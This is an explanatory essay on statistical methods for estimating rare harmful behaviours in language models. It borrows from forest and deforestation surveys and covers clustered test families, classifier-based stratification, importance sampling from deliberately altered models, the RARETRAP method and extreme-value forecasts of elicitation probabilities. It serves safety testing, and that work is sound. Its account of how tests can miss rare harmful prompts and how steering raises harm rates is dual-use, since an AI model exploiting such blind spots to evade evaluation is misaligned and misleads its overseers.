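Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be especially valuable for rare outcomes, where direct estimates are least precise. That may be right, but the standard formula can fail badly for such outcomes. Suppose a tester runs 100 tests in each of 50 families. The true rate is 0.1% in 49 families and 5% in the other, and the tester knows the average and variance of the rates.

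Most of the 49 families will show no occurrences. Their estimated sampling variance is then zero, so γ equals 1 and the formula gives a rate of exactly zero. If the dangerous family shows five occurrences, its direct estimate of 5% has a large variance, so γ is only 0.09 and the formula gives 0.6%, about eight times too low. Because the formula lowers the high estimates without raising the zeros, it also understates the overall risk.

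One solution is to use the average rate to calculate a common variance for all 50 families, instead of calculating each family's variance from its own few results. The estimates then become 3.6% for the dangerous family and 0.06% for a family with no occurrences. Goerndt and colleagues smoothed variances across counties for a similar reason. Another option is a statistical model that works with counts directly, which gives almost the same answers in this example. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses such a model for accuracy on several tasks.

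Even the better estimate of 3.6% is below the true 5%, so a safety tester should report the direct result for any family with several occurrences, whatever the smoothed figure is. For a family with no tests, the synthetic estimate is the only one available, and Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when that estimate is reliable.

### Whether benchmark questions are a sample of anything

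A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. A benchmark score might estimate either of two quantities. **Benchmark accuracy** is how well an AI model does on those particular questions. **Generalized accuracy** is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as NIST AI 800-3.

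The two quantities have different errors. Let σ_B² be the variance between questions in the AI model's chance of success, and σ_W² the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. If a tester asks n questions k times each, the variance of the average score is

- σ_W² / (nk) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
- σ_B² / n + σ_W² / (nk) as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Suppose an AI model scores 80% on 200 questions, with σ_B² = 0.12 and σ_W² = 0.04. If the tester asks each question once, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 for generalized accuracy. Asking each question ten times lowers the standard error to 0.4 for benchmark accuracy, but only to 2.5 for generalized accuracy. To estimate generalized accuracy much more precisely, the tester needs more questions.

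Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets the chance p of a correct answer by

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty.

It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, some of which the tester can check against the data. Two AI models may also differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions, according to the summary.

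The analysis also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them, and two families with the same average can differ in both. The AI models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they tended to get the same question right or wrong every time. They were less consistent on each argument question, and those questions differed less from one another.

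People may be poor judges of which questions are alike for an AI model. GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled their questions by difficulty, but the labels correlated only weakly with how difficult the questions were for 22 AI models. A tester who groups tasks by how they look should therefore check the grouping against results.

The bigger problem with generalized accuracy is defining the population. Analysts often assume that one exists. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), for example, defines accuracy over a probability distribution of inputs and estimates it from a benchmark's questions. But nobody drew those questions at random from a list. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks on which earlier AI models had failed to beat the average human rater, and GPQA-Diamond of questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

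No one can calculate the inclusion probability of a question that an author might have written but did not. The population is hypothetical and consists of whatever questions the same authors and filters would produce if they continued. Model-based inference about forests relies on a similar hypothetical population, which Saarela calls a superpopulation. But a forester can usually check the result by measuring more of the forest, while a tester would have to commission new questions.

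Here, the assumption of **exchangeability** replaces random selection. Questions are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, the tester has no reason to expect some of them to behave differently from others. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), exchangeable wordings of a prompt must keep the same task or grading rubric, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A wording that turns a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one belongs to a different family.

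A confidence interval for generalized accuracy still helps to show whether one AI model would probably score higher than another on a new set of questions from the same source. But it does not extend to the tasks that users bring, because those come from a different source and change over time.

A larger benchmark would not solve this. Kawano and colleagues sampled from conversations that users had rated, making responses the users had rejected about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias remained as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

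In some tests, however, the questions are drawn at random. Kawano and colleagues sampled from a complete list of 9,324 questions, and OpenAI samples from a log of conversations. A program that generates tasks at random from a template also defines its population exactly, although that population may be very narrow.

### When 1,000 tasks are worth 149

A tester may write one scenario about a cyberattack and produce 20 versions of it by changing names and details. If the model behaves dangerously in one version, it will probably do so in others. The 20 results then carry less information than 20 unrelated tasks would. Survey statisticians call such a group a cluster and measure the loss with the **design effect**:

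design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 50 families of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 tasks carry as much information as 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149, independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.6 times what the ordinary formula gives. Longjohn and colleagues make the general point that if results on different tasks are positively correlated, assuming independence makes the variance too small.

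This calculation applies when the 50 families are clusters sampled from a much larger number. If they are the only families in the population, they are strata, and similarity within them makes the estimate more precise. With families of equal size, the same 1,000 tasks would be worth 1,000 / 0.7, or about 1,430, independent ones. The American inventory avoids the problem of similarity within clusters by treating each plot's four circles as one observation.

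When families are only a sample, adding tasks to the same ones brings little. With a correlation of 0.3, the results are:

| Families | Tasks per family | Total tasks | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

However many tasks the tester adds to the 50 families, the whole set can never provide more information than 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent tasks. A new family usually takes more work than another version of an old one, because someone has to think of it. But with these figures, replacing repeated versions with new families would be worthwhile even if each task took five times as much work.

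Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no occurrences. If none of 1,000 independent tasks shows the behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. If the model either always or never shows the behaviour within a family, the 1,000 tasks in 50 families amount to only 50 independent results, and the limit is about 6%. Between these extremes, the limit depends on how the rates vary across families. It is about 1% if they follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for rates between 0 and 1) with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same family. A tester who has seen no occurrences cannot estimate the correlation from the results, and so must choose between these limits using other evidence, such as earlier tests.

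### An average of 1% can hide very different risks

Suppose a family has an average rate of 1%. As with prevalence, this may mean that every task has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, or that one task in 100 always does. A single use of a random task is equally risky in both cases, but people who try repeatedly or share what works face very different odds. For 1,000 people seeking the behaviour, the expected number who obtain it is:

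| What the 1,000 people do | Every task at 1% | One task in 100 at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Each tries a different task once | 10 | 10 |
| Each tries the same task 100 times | 634 | 10 |
| All try once, using a task that has worked before | 10 | 1,000 |

If every task has a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, repeated attempts are dangerous, and a developer could reduce the risk by limiting them. If the behaviour is concentrated in a few tasks, repeating a failed task achieves nothing, but a successful prompt works for everyone once it is published. People can also reword a failed request, which may amount to trying a new task. If it does, persistence helps them in both cases.

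A tester cannot distinguish the two patterns from one response per task, but repeating a single task many times is a poor way to estimate the average. If the behaviour is concentrated in one task in 100, the tester has a 99% chance of picking a harmless task, and would then learn nothing about the rest of the family from 300 clean responses.

A mixed plan, such as using 1,000 responses to run 100 tasks ten times each, can also go wrong. If every task has the same 1% rate, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, the same as from running 1,000 tasks once each. If the behaviour is concentrated in a few dangerous tasks, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, and there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of them.

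Running many different tasks once and repeating only those that show the behaviour is more efficient than running every task twice. The first occurrence takes 100 tests on average, and about 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding one. When the tester repeats that task, the behaviour will recur 1% of the time under the even pattern and every time under the concentrated one, so a single repeat almost settles which pattern holds. Running every task twice would take about 600 responses for the same 95% chance of seeing the behaviour recur under the concentrated pattern.

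Most families probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and repeats can show where. If a task drawn at random shows the behaviour once, the chance that it will do so again is

p + ρ(1 − p),

where p is the average rate and ρ is now the correlation between responses to the same task. When p is small, this is almost equal to ρ. If 30% of the tasks that showed the behaviour do so again on a second run, the correlation is about 0.3. With only ten such tasks the estimate would be very rough, but the repeats cost almost nothing compared with the 1,000 or so tests needed to find them.

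The same method works for whole families. After a task shows the behaviour, the tester can run a different random task from the same family. The share of these follow-up tests that show the behaviour is close to the correlation within families, the figure the design effect requires. A high share means the family is a meaningful unit for this behaviour. If the share is close to the average rate, the tester has learned almost nothing from the grouping about where the behaviour occurs.

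## Sampling rare events more heavily in deforestation surveys and in model testing

Deforestation usually affects a small share of a region's land, so a random sample contains few cases. Surveyors use a satellite map to find likely cases, check many of those, and reweight the results. An AI tester could do the same with a classifier that flags suspicious responses. This saves a lot of checking, but the estimate depends heavily on the few cases that the map or classifier missed.

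### How surveys estimate deforested area

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) sets out the procedure that many surveys follow. Surveyors use satellite images from two dates to map each pixel as deforested, stable forest or some other class. They draw random points within each class, and analysts examine each point, often on sharper images, to decide what happened there. Surveyors then use the map classes as strata in the usual weighted average.

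In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) advise against measuring deforestation by simply counting the pixels that a map shows as deforested, because every map contains errors. They recommend spending at least 30% of a mapping project's budget on checking the map's accuracy. A developer who reports the share of responses that a classifier flags has a similar problem, because classifiers also make errors.

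Olofsson and colleagues work through a hypothetical region of 900,000 hectares, where a map shows that 2% of the land lost its forest between 2000 and 2010. If surveyors spread 640 points in proportion to area, only about 13 would fall in that class. Olofsson and colleagues instead recommend 50 to 100 points for each rare class, with the rest divided among the common classes by area. They settle on 75, with these results:

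| Map class | Share of area | Points checked | Points found deforested | Contribution to estimate (hectares) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforested | 2% | 75 | 66 | 15,840 | 5% |
| Forest gain | 1.5% | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Stable forest | 32% | 165 | 1 | 1,745 | 31% |
| Stable non-forest | 64.5% | 325 | 2 | 3,572 | 64% |

The estimated deforested area is 21,158 hectares, with a 95% margin of error of 6,158 hectares. Only three of the 490 points in the stable classes were deforested, but they account for a quarter of the estimated area and 95% of its variance. If the sample had missed them, the estimate would have been 15,840 hectares, with a misleadingly small margin of about 1,330.

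Surveyors call these missed cases **omission errors**. Olofsson (2025) explains in *Accuracy and Area Estimation* that they matter so much because each one comes from a very large stratum and so counts for a large area. Here, a point in the stable non-forest class represents about 1,790 hectares, compared with 240 for a point in the deforested class.

Some countries receive payments for reducing deforestation. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, warn that omission errors can prevent a country from proving a reduction and so from being paid. If a country cut deforestation by a quarter and measured the change with two independent surveys like the one above, the fall would be about 5,300 hectares but the margin of error on the difference would be about 8,700, so the country could not demonstrate the reduction.

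Checking more of the mapped deforestation would barely reduce the variance, because that class contributes only 5% of it. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) makes the general point that sampling the "change" class heavily is a good way to learn how often the map is right when it shows change, but not necessarily to estimate the area that changed.

### One missed case among the unflagged responses

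Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an AI model's responses, and people check 1,000 flagged responses and 1,000 unflagged ones. They confirm the behaviour in 200 of the flagged responses and none of the unflagged ones. The estimated rate across all responses is 0.01 × 20%, or 0.20%, with a standard error of 0.013 percentage points.

Now suppose they also find one case among the unflagged responses. That case represents about 0.1% of all traffic. This one response out of 2,000 raises the estimate by half, to 0.30%, and makes the standard error eight times as large, at 0.10 percentage points.

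The larger standard error better reflects the uncertainty. If one in every 1,000 unflagged responses shows the behaviour, the true rate is 0.30%, but the 1,000 unflagged checks have a 37% chance of finding no case. The tester would then report 0.20% with the much smaller standard error, although by the rule of three the true rate could be up to 0.30 points higher.

To estimate the overall rate, the tester should check mostly unflagged responses. With these rates, Neyman allocation would put about 1,770 of the 2,000 checks there and lower the standard error from 0.10 to 0.08 percentage points. An even split is better for learning how often the classifier's flags are correct.

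Some mistakes by the people who check responses also change the estimate more than others. Wrongly confirming one unflagged response changes it as much as wrongly confirming 99 flagged ones. Surveyors have the same problem when analysts misread an image. *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators* finds that such errors bias the estimated areas, and that ignoring them can make standard errors too small by a factor of up to 2.3. It would be sensible for a second person to review every case found among the unflagged responses, and with so few cases this would take little time.

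Surveyors can also reduce the weight of omission errors by splitting the large stratum. Missed deforestation tends to lie near deforestation the map detected, so some surveyors treat a buffer around the mapped patches as a separate stratum. A missed case in the buffer then carries only the buffer's small weight.

The natural counterpart for AI is a stratum of near misses, responses that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Suppose near misses make up 4% of traffic but contain 90% of the missed cases. If the tester divides the 1,000 checks of unflagged responses equally between near misses and the other unflagged responses, the standard error falls from 0.10 to about 0.05 percentage points.

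However, only 500 checks now cover the remaining 95% of traffic. If they find nothing, which is likely, the rule of three still allows for up to 0.57 percentage points there, compared with 0.30 for all unflagged traffic before. The buffer also makes more sense for forests than for model traffic, because people often clear land next to land that is already cleared, while a new kind of misuse might look harmless to the classifier and get a very low score.

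### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

All of these estimates follow one rule, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. If unit i has the value yᵢ and an inclusion probability of πᵢ, the **Horvitz–Thompson estimator** of the population total is

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers the sampled units. A unit with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times, because on average nine others like it stayed out of the sample.

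In a million responses, the classifier above flags 10,000, and each of these has a 1 in 10 chance of being checked. Each of the 990,000 unflagged responses has a 1 in 990 chance. The 200 cases found among the flagged responses therefore count as 2,000, and the one found among the unflagged responses counts as 990, for an estimated total of 2,990 in a million, or 0.30%.

The estimator is unbiased for any choice of probabilities, as long as the tester knows them for the sampled units and no unit has a probability of zero. Over many repeated samples, unit i is included in a share πᵢ of them and adds yᵢ / πᵢ to the estimate each time, so it adds yᵢ on average. OpenAI's suggestion to sample risky conversations more heavily would fit this rule well. But a developer who reviews the conversations users complained about can't weight the results, because nobody knows how likely a user is to complain.

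The rule doesn't specify which probabilities to use. Ideally they would be proportional to the values being measured, because every sampled unit would then contribute the same amount and the estimate would depend little on which units were drawn. In the 1960s Lewis Grosenbaugh of the U.S. Forest Service found a practical way to approximate this when estimating the volume of timber for sale. He called it **3P sampling**, for probability proportional to prediction.

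A forester visits every tree, guesses its volume, and draws a random number from a fixed range. If the number is no larger than the guess, the forester measures the tree carefully. Suppose there are 10,000 trees, the guesses add up to 8,000 cubic metres, and the random numbers run from 0 to 80. A tree with a guess of 0.8 cubic metres has a 1% chance of being measured, and one with a guess of 1.6 has a 2% chance. The forester will measure about 100 trees.

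If the measured trees have on average 5% more wood than the guesses, the estimated total is 8,000 × 1.05, or 8,400 cubic metres. Consistent errors in the guesses don't harm the estimate as long as they are a similar percentage for each tree. If the ratio of measured to guessed volume has a standard deviation of 15%, the standard error is about 1.5%. The plain Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be much less precise here, because the number of trees selected varies by about 10% and the total would vary with it.

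Checking responses in the same way, in proportion to a classifier's predicted chance of misbehaviour, would be a serious mistake for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the classifier predicts a 20% chance for flagged responses and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. Only about ten of 2,000 checks would go to unflagged responses, and each of those would stand for 100,000 others. One confirmed case among them would raise the estimated rate from 0.2% to about 10%.

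A tree's volume is usually close to the guess, but a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't. When the behaviour occurs in a response with a tiny predicted chance, dividing by that chance produces a very large number. Checking responses in proportion to the square root of the predicted chance, as Neyman allocation roughly does, would assign about 820 of the 2,000 checks to unflagged responses.

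### Basu's elephants

In 1971 the statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated an extreme case of this danger with a story. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but has time to weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample, so they agree to choose one elephant at random, with a 99% chance of picking Sambo and a 1 in 4,900 chance of picking each of the other 49.

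The draw picks Sambo, as expected. The owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50 to estimate the herd's total, but the Horvitz–Thompson rule requires dividing it by 0.99, Sambo's probability of selection. This gives an estimate barely above Sambo's own weight. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the largest elephant, the rule would have multiplied his weight by 4,900.

If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is about 4 tonnes 99% of the time and 19,600 tonnes the other 1%. Its average is exactly 200 tonnes, so it is unbiased, but no single estimate is close to the herd's actual weight.

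In reply to Basu, Jaroslav Hájek suggested dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the sampling weights, then multiplying by the number of units in the population. In the circus example, this gives 50 times the weight of whichever elephant is chosen, as the owner wanted.

Hájek's remedy of dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't help in the classifier example, because the weights of the 2,000 checked responses already add up to exactly a million. Setting a minimum inclusion probability does help. If every response has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, no single case can add more than 0.1 percentage points to a rate based on a million responses.

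### Searching around each case

Some rare trees grow in patches, so a plot that contains one probably has more nearby. Steven Thompson introduced **adaptive cluster sampling** in 1990 to make use of this. A crew visits a random sample of plots. Wherever it finds the species, it also visits the neighbouring plots, and it keeps going outwards until it reaches plots without any.

A simple average over all the plots visited would be too high, because the crew adds plots where the species is common. One correction averages over only the original plots, but replaces each plot's count with the average count for its patch. Suppose 99 of 100 original plots are empty and the other lands in a patch of 20 plots with 60 trees in total. That plot has ten trees, so using its own count gives an estimate of 0.10 trees per plot. The patch averages three trees per plot, so the corrected estimate is 0.03. The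 corrected estimate is more stable because it would be the same wherever in the patch the original plot had fallen.

An AI tester could similarly follow up each dangerous response by checking the most similar conversations in the log. This would be a good way to find examples to study, but it adds almost nothing to an estimate of prevalence when the outcome is yes or no. Each patch contains only responses that show the behaviour, so its average is 1, the same as the value of the original response. Following up can help when the tester records a quantity that varies within the patch, such as severity.

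The tester also has to draw the follow-up conversations from the log. New wordings of a dangerous request may reveal a lot about the model, but they were not part of the population the tester set out to measure.

### Sampling from an altered model

The methods above choose among responses that already exist. A developer can also generate new ones from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this approach to estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful response. They changed the model's internal activity as it wrote, collected responses from this altered version, and corrected for the change. Statisticians call this **importance sampling**.

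The correction is possible because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, q(x) the probability that the altered version does, and h(x) equal 1 if a grader judges the response harmful and 0 otherwise. With k responses from the altered version, the estimate is

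(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

This is the same idea as dividing by the inclusion probability. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a response, that response counts as a thousandth of a response.

Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the altered version are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 9%. If the tester had sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. They would need about 1.25 million responses from the original model to match the 9% error.

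Actual savings are smaller because the weights vary. When Angell and colleagues altered a model more strongly, it misbehaved more often, but its responses were less like the original model's. They therefore adjusted the strength of the change, blended the altered and original models, and could let the original take over after the opening of a response. They chose the settings using a tenth of the prompts, then applied them to all the prompts.

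They tested the method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 direct samples per request as the benchmark. Importance sampling generally matched the benchmark with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested it on two milder problems, flattery and invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rarest.

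The benchmark is too small to verify the lowest estimates. Its 10,000 samples contain one harmful response on average when the rate is 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which they contained none. Some of the published estimates are far lower than that rate. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, and a rewording with much the same meaning raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues checked the riskiest rewordings by direct sampling, and harmful responses appeared about as soon as predicted, but no one can check an estimate of 5 in a trillion that way.

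A very low estimate can mean that the behaviour is very rare, but it can also mean that the altered version seldom gives some of the harmful responses that the original gives. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful response to a prompt, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered version gives the first kind 20% of the time and the second only once in 100,000 responses. A sample of 500 will miss the second kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the other 0.5% of samples, one response of the second kind has a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. As with Basu's elephants, the estimates are correct on average even though every one of them is wrong. A tester can guard against this by checking whether estimates from several differently altered versions agree.

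Long responses are also difficult to handle because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. If each ratio varies independently by about 10%, 100-token responses need nearly three times as many samples as they would with equal weights, and 1,000-token responses need about 22,000 times as many. Letting the original model take over early avoids this, because the ratio is exactly 1 from then on, but it works only if the opening largely determines whether the response is harmful. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend the method to models that reason at length and to conversations with several turns, but they tested it only on single replies without such reasoning.

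The grader's mistakes also affect the method's estimates. In the direct samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would by itself flag at least one response for 63% of the requests. The true error rate is probably lower, since the same grader flagged at least one response from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 17.9% of requests. But people would need to check the flagged responses to know how much of the 74% is real.

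Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals, so developers can use it on their own models but outsiders can use it only on open ones. It reduces the computation needed to test each prompt, but it doesn't make dangerous prompts easier to find. To estimate prevalence, a developer would still have to draw prompts at random from real use and average the results. If only one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, the sample needs hundreds of thousands of prompts, however little computation each one takes.

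### Estimating severe behaviour in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RARETRAP that needs no access to the model's internals. It estimates the chance that a random prompt produces a response beyond a chosen level of severity. They measured severity by the length of the response or by how much it repeated itself, both of which waste computing power. The steps are:

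1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses, and use the lowest severity among them as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts. Accept a change if the response still reaches the threshold, and otherwise count the old prompt again. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target.

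Each threshold keeps a tenth of the prompts. After r thresholds, the estimated probability is therefore

0.1ʳ × (share of the final 1,000 prompts that reach the target).

For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The first threshold was 440 tokens and the second was 645. After the second threshold, 33.1% of prompts reached the target. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%, and it took 2,800 responses.

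The advantage is modest at that rate, since 2,800 direct samples would have contained about nine such responses. It grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, because each further tenfold drop in the rate requires only 900 more responses. Estimating a rate of one in a million would take about 5,500 responses, while direct sampling would need a million to expect a single case.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. The average of the five runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval in all four settings, and so did most individual runs. The researchers make no claim about RARETRAP's accuracy for much rarer events. In 16 of their 40 evaluations of open models, the behaviour was so common that 200 direct samples were enough.

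RARETRAP's estimates do not describe real use, and Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as deployment rates. RARETRAP turns random numbers into 40-token prompts, using a map of how a second, "surrogate" model represents tokens. The inclusion probabilities are known, as they are in a forest survey, but the population of prompts is artificial. Changing the surrogate changes that population and can change the estimate by up to a factor of 100. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and to 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model.

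RARETRAP can also get stuck when many responses have the same severity. In one variation for Qwen3-14B, two consecutive thresholds were 275 tokens, so a whole round of sampling made no progress. The run used 5,500 responses and gave no estimate. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that such ties can bias the results and that their software doesn't yet correct for them.

This would be a bigger problem for dangerous capabilities. If a model refuses almost every request for help with a weapon, nearly all responses have a severity of zero, so the tester has no meaningful top tenth to keep. They would need a finer scale, such as how much relevant detail a response contains.

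Even with a good scale, the method relies on small changes turning prompts that produce mildly severe responses into prompts that produce very severe ones. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces a very severe response, but those prompts are unlike any that produce mildly severe ones. The first 1,000 prompts have only a 10% chance of including one, and if they don't, the later rounds are unlikely to find any. A tester can partly check for this problem by including known dangerous prompts from other tests in the population and seeing whether the method finds them when it starts from other prompts.

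## Forecasting behaviours and failure types that testing never showed

Testers who have never seen a behaviour can still look for signs that it will appear later. One sign is how close the riskiest test prompts came to producing it. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from this to much larger numbers of prompts. Another sign is how many types of failure turned up only once. Ecologists use the same kind of count to estimate how many species they have missed. Both methods assume that future cases will come from the same population as the sample.

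### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

A reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so 1,000 harmless replies all look alike, even though the elicitation probabilities of their prompts can differ greatly. One prompt may produce the behaviour once in a thousand attempts and another once in a trillion. The largest of these probabilities give some indication of what a bigger set of prompts would contain.

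Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 100%. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they assume that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in n then scores above

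ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and converting this back gives exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) as the forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest of n prompts.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
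|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 18% | Forecast |

Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly not show the behaviour. If the line holds, sampling one reply to each of 100,000 prompts has about a 77% chance of showing it at least once.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. As the number of independent draws grows, the distribution of the largest one, suitably rescaled, can approach only three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, arises when high values become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. Each equal step up in score then divides the number of prompts above it by about the same factor, so plotting that number on a logarithmic scale gives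 a straight line.

The theory does not guarantee that these scores follow the Gumbel shape. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training, where a language model's average error falls along a similar line as developers use more computing power. Trying more prompts is also a kind of search, so the highest score might improve in the same way. The analogy makes the line plausible, but its accuracy still has to be tested.

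### How well the line forecast larger samples

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They had another model write 100,000 requests on each of 19 dangerous subjects, then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful reply. They compared the method with one they call log-normal, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

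They forecast two other quantities as well: the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one occurrence. The mean errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
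| Chance of at least one occurrence (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Of the forecasts of the riskiest prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, so the others must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

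For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line underestimated the riskiest prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The line's mean error also fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test requests to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed.

Because a single harmful sentence poorly represents everything harmful that a model might write, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a revealing keyword. The mean forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much higher, which left less room for error. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

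In all these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the deployment was at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. A developer who used 1,000 prompts to forecast a billion uses would have to extend the line across six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but checking it would mean measuring a billion elicitation probabilities, which is impractical.

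### Later tests of the line

In the most thorough follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested 11 open models on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for all 11 models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the riskiest prompt's probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This ratio showed no clear trend with model size.

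In a test of only 44 prompts, the ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of the sample, so they are hardly extreme. But larger tests had errors in the other direction. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum tried, which included reply length and offensive words. They suspect that three of these scores have a ceiling just beyond the range of the test, and the line continues past it.

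Some of the error is chance, because the highest test score comes from a single prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of placing that score on the line also makes forecasts slightly too high on average. Other errors depend on the model. If its risk scores climb faster and faster among the rarest prompts, a straight line will make forecasts too low.

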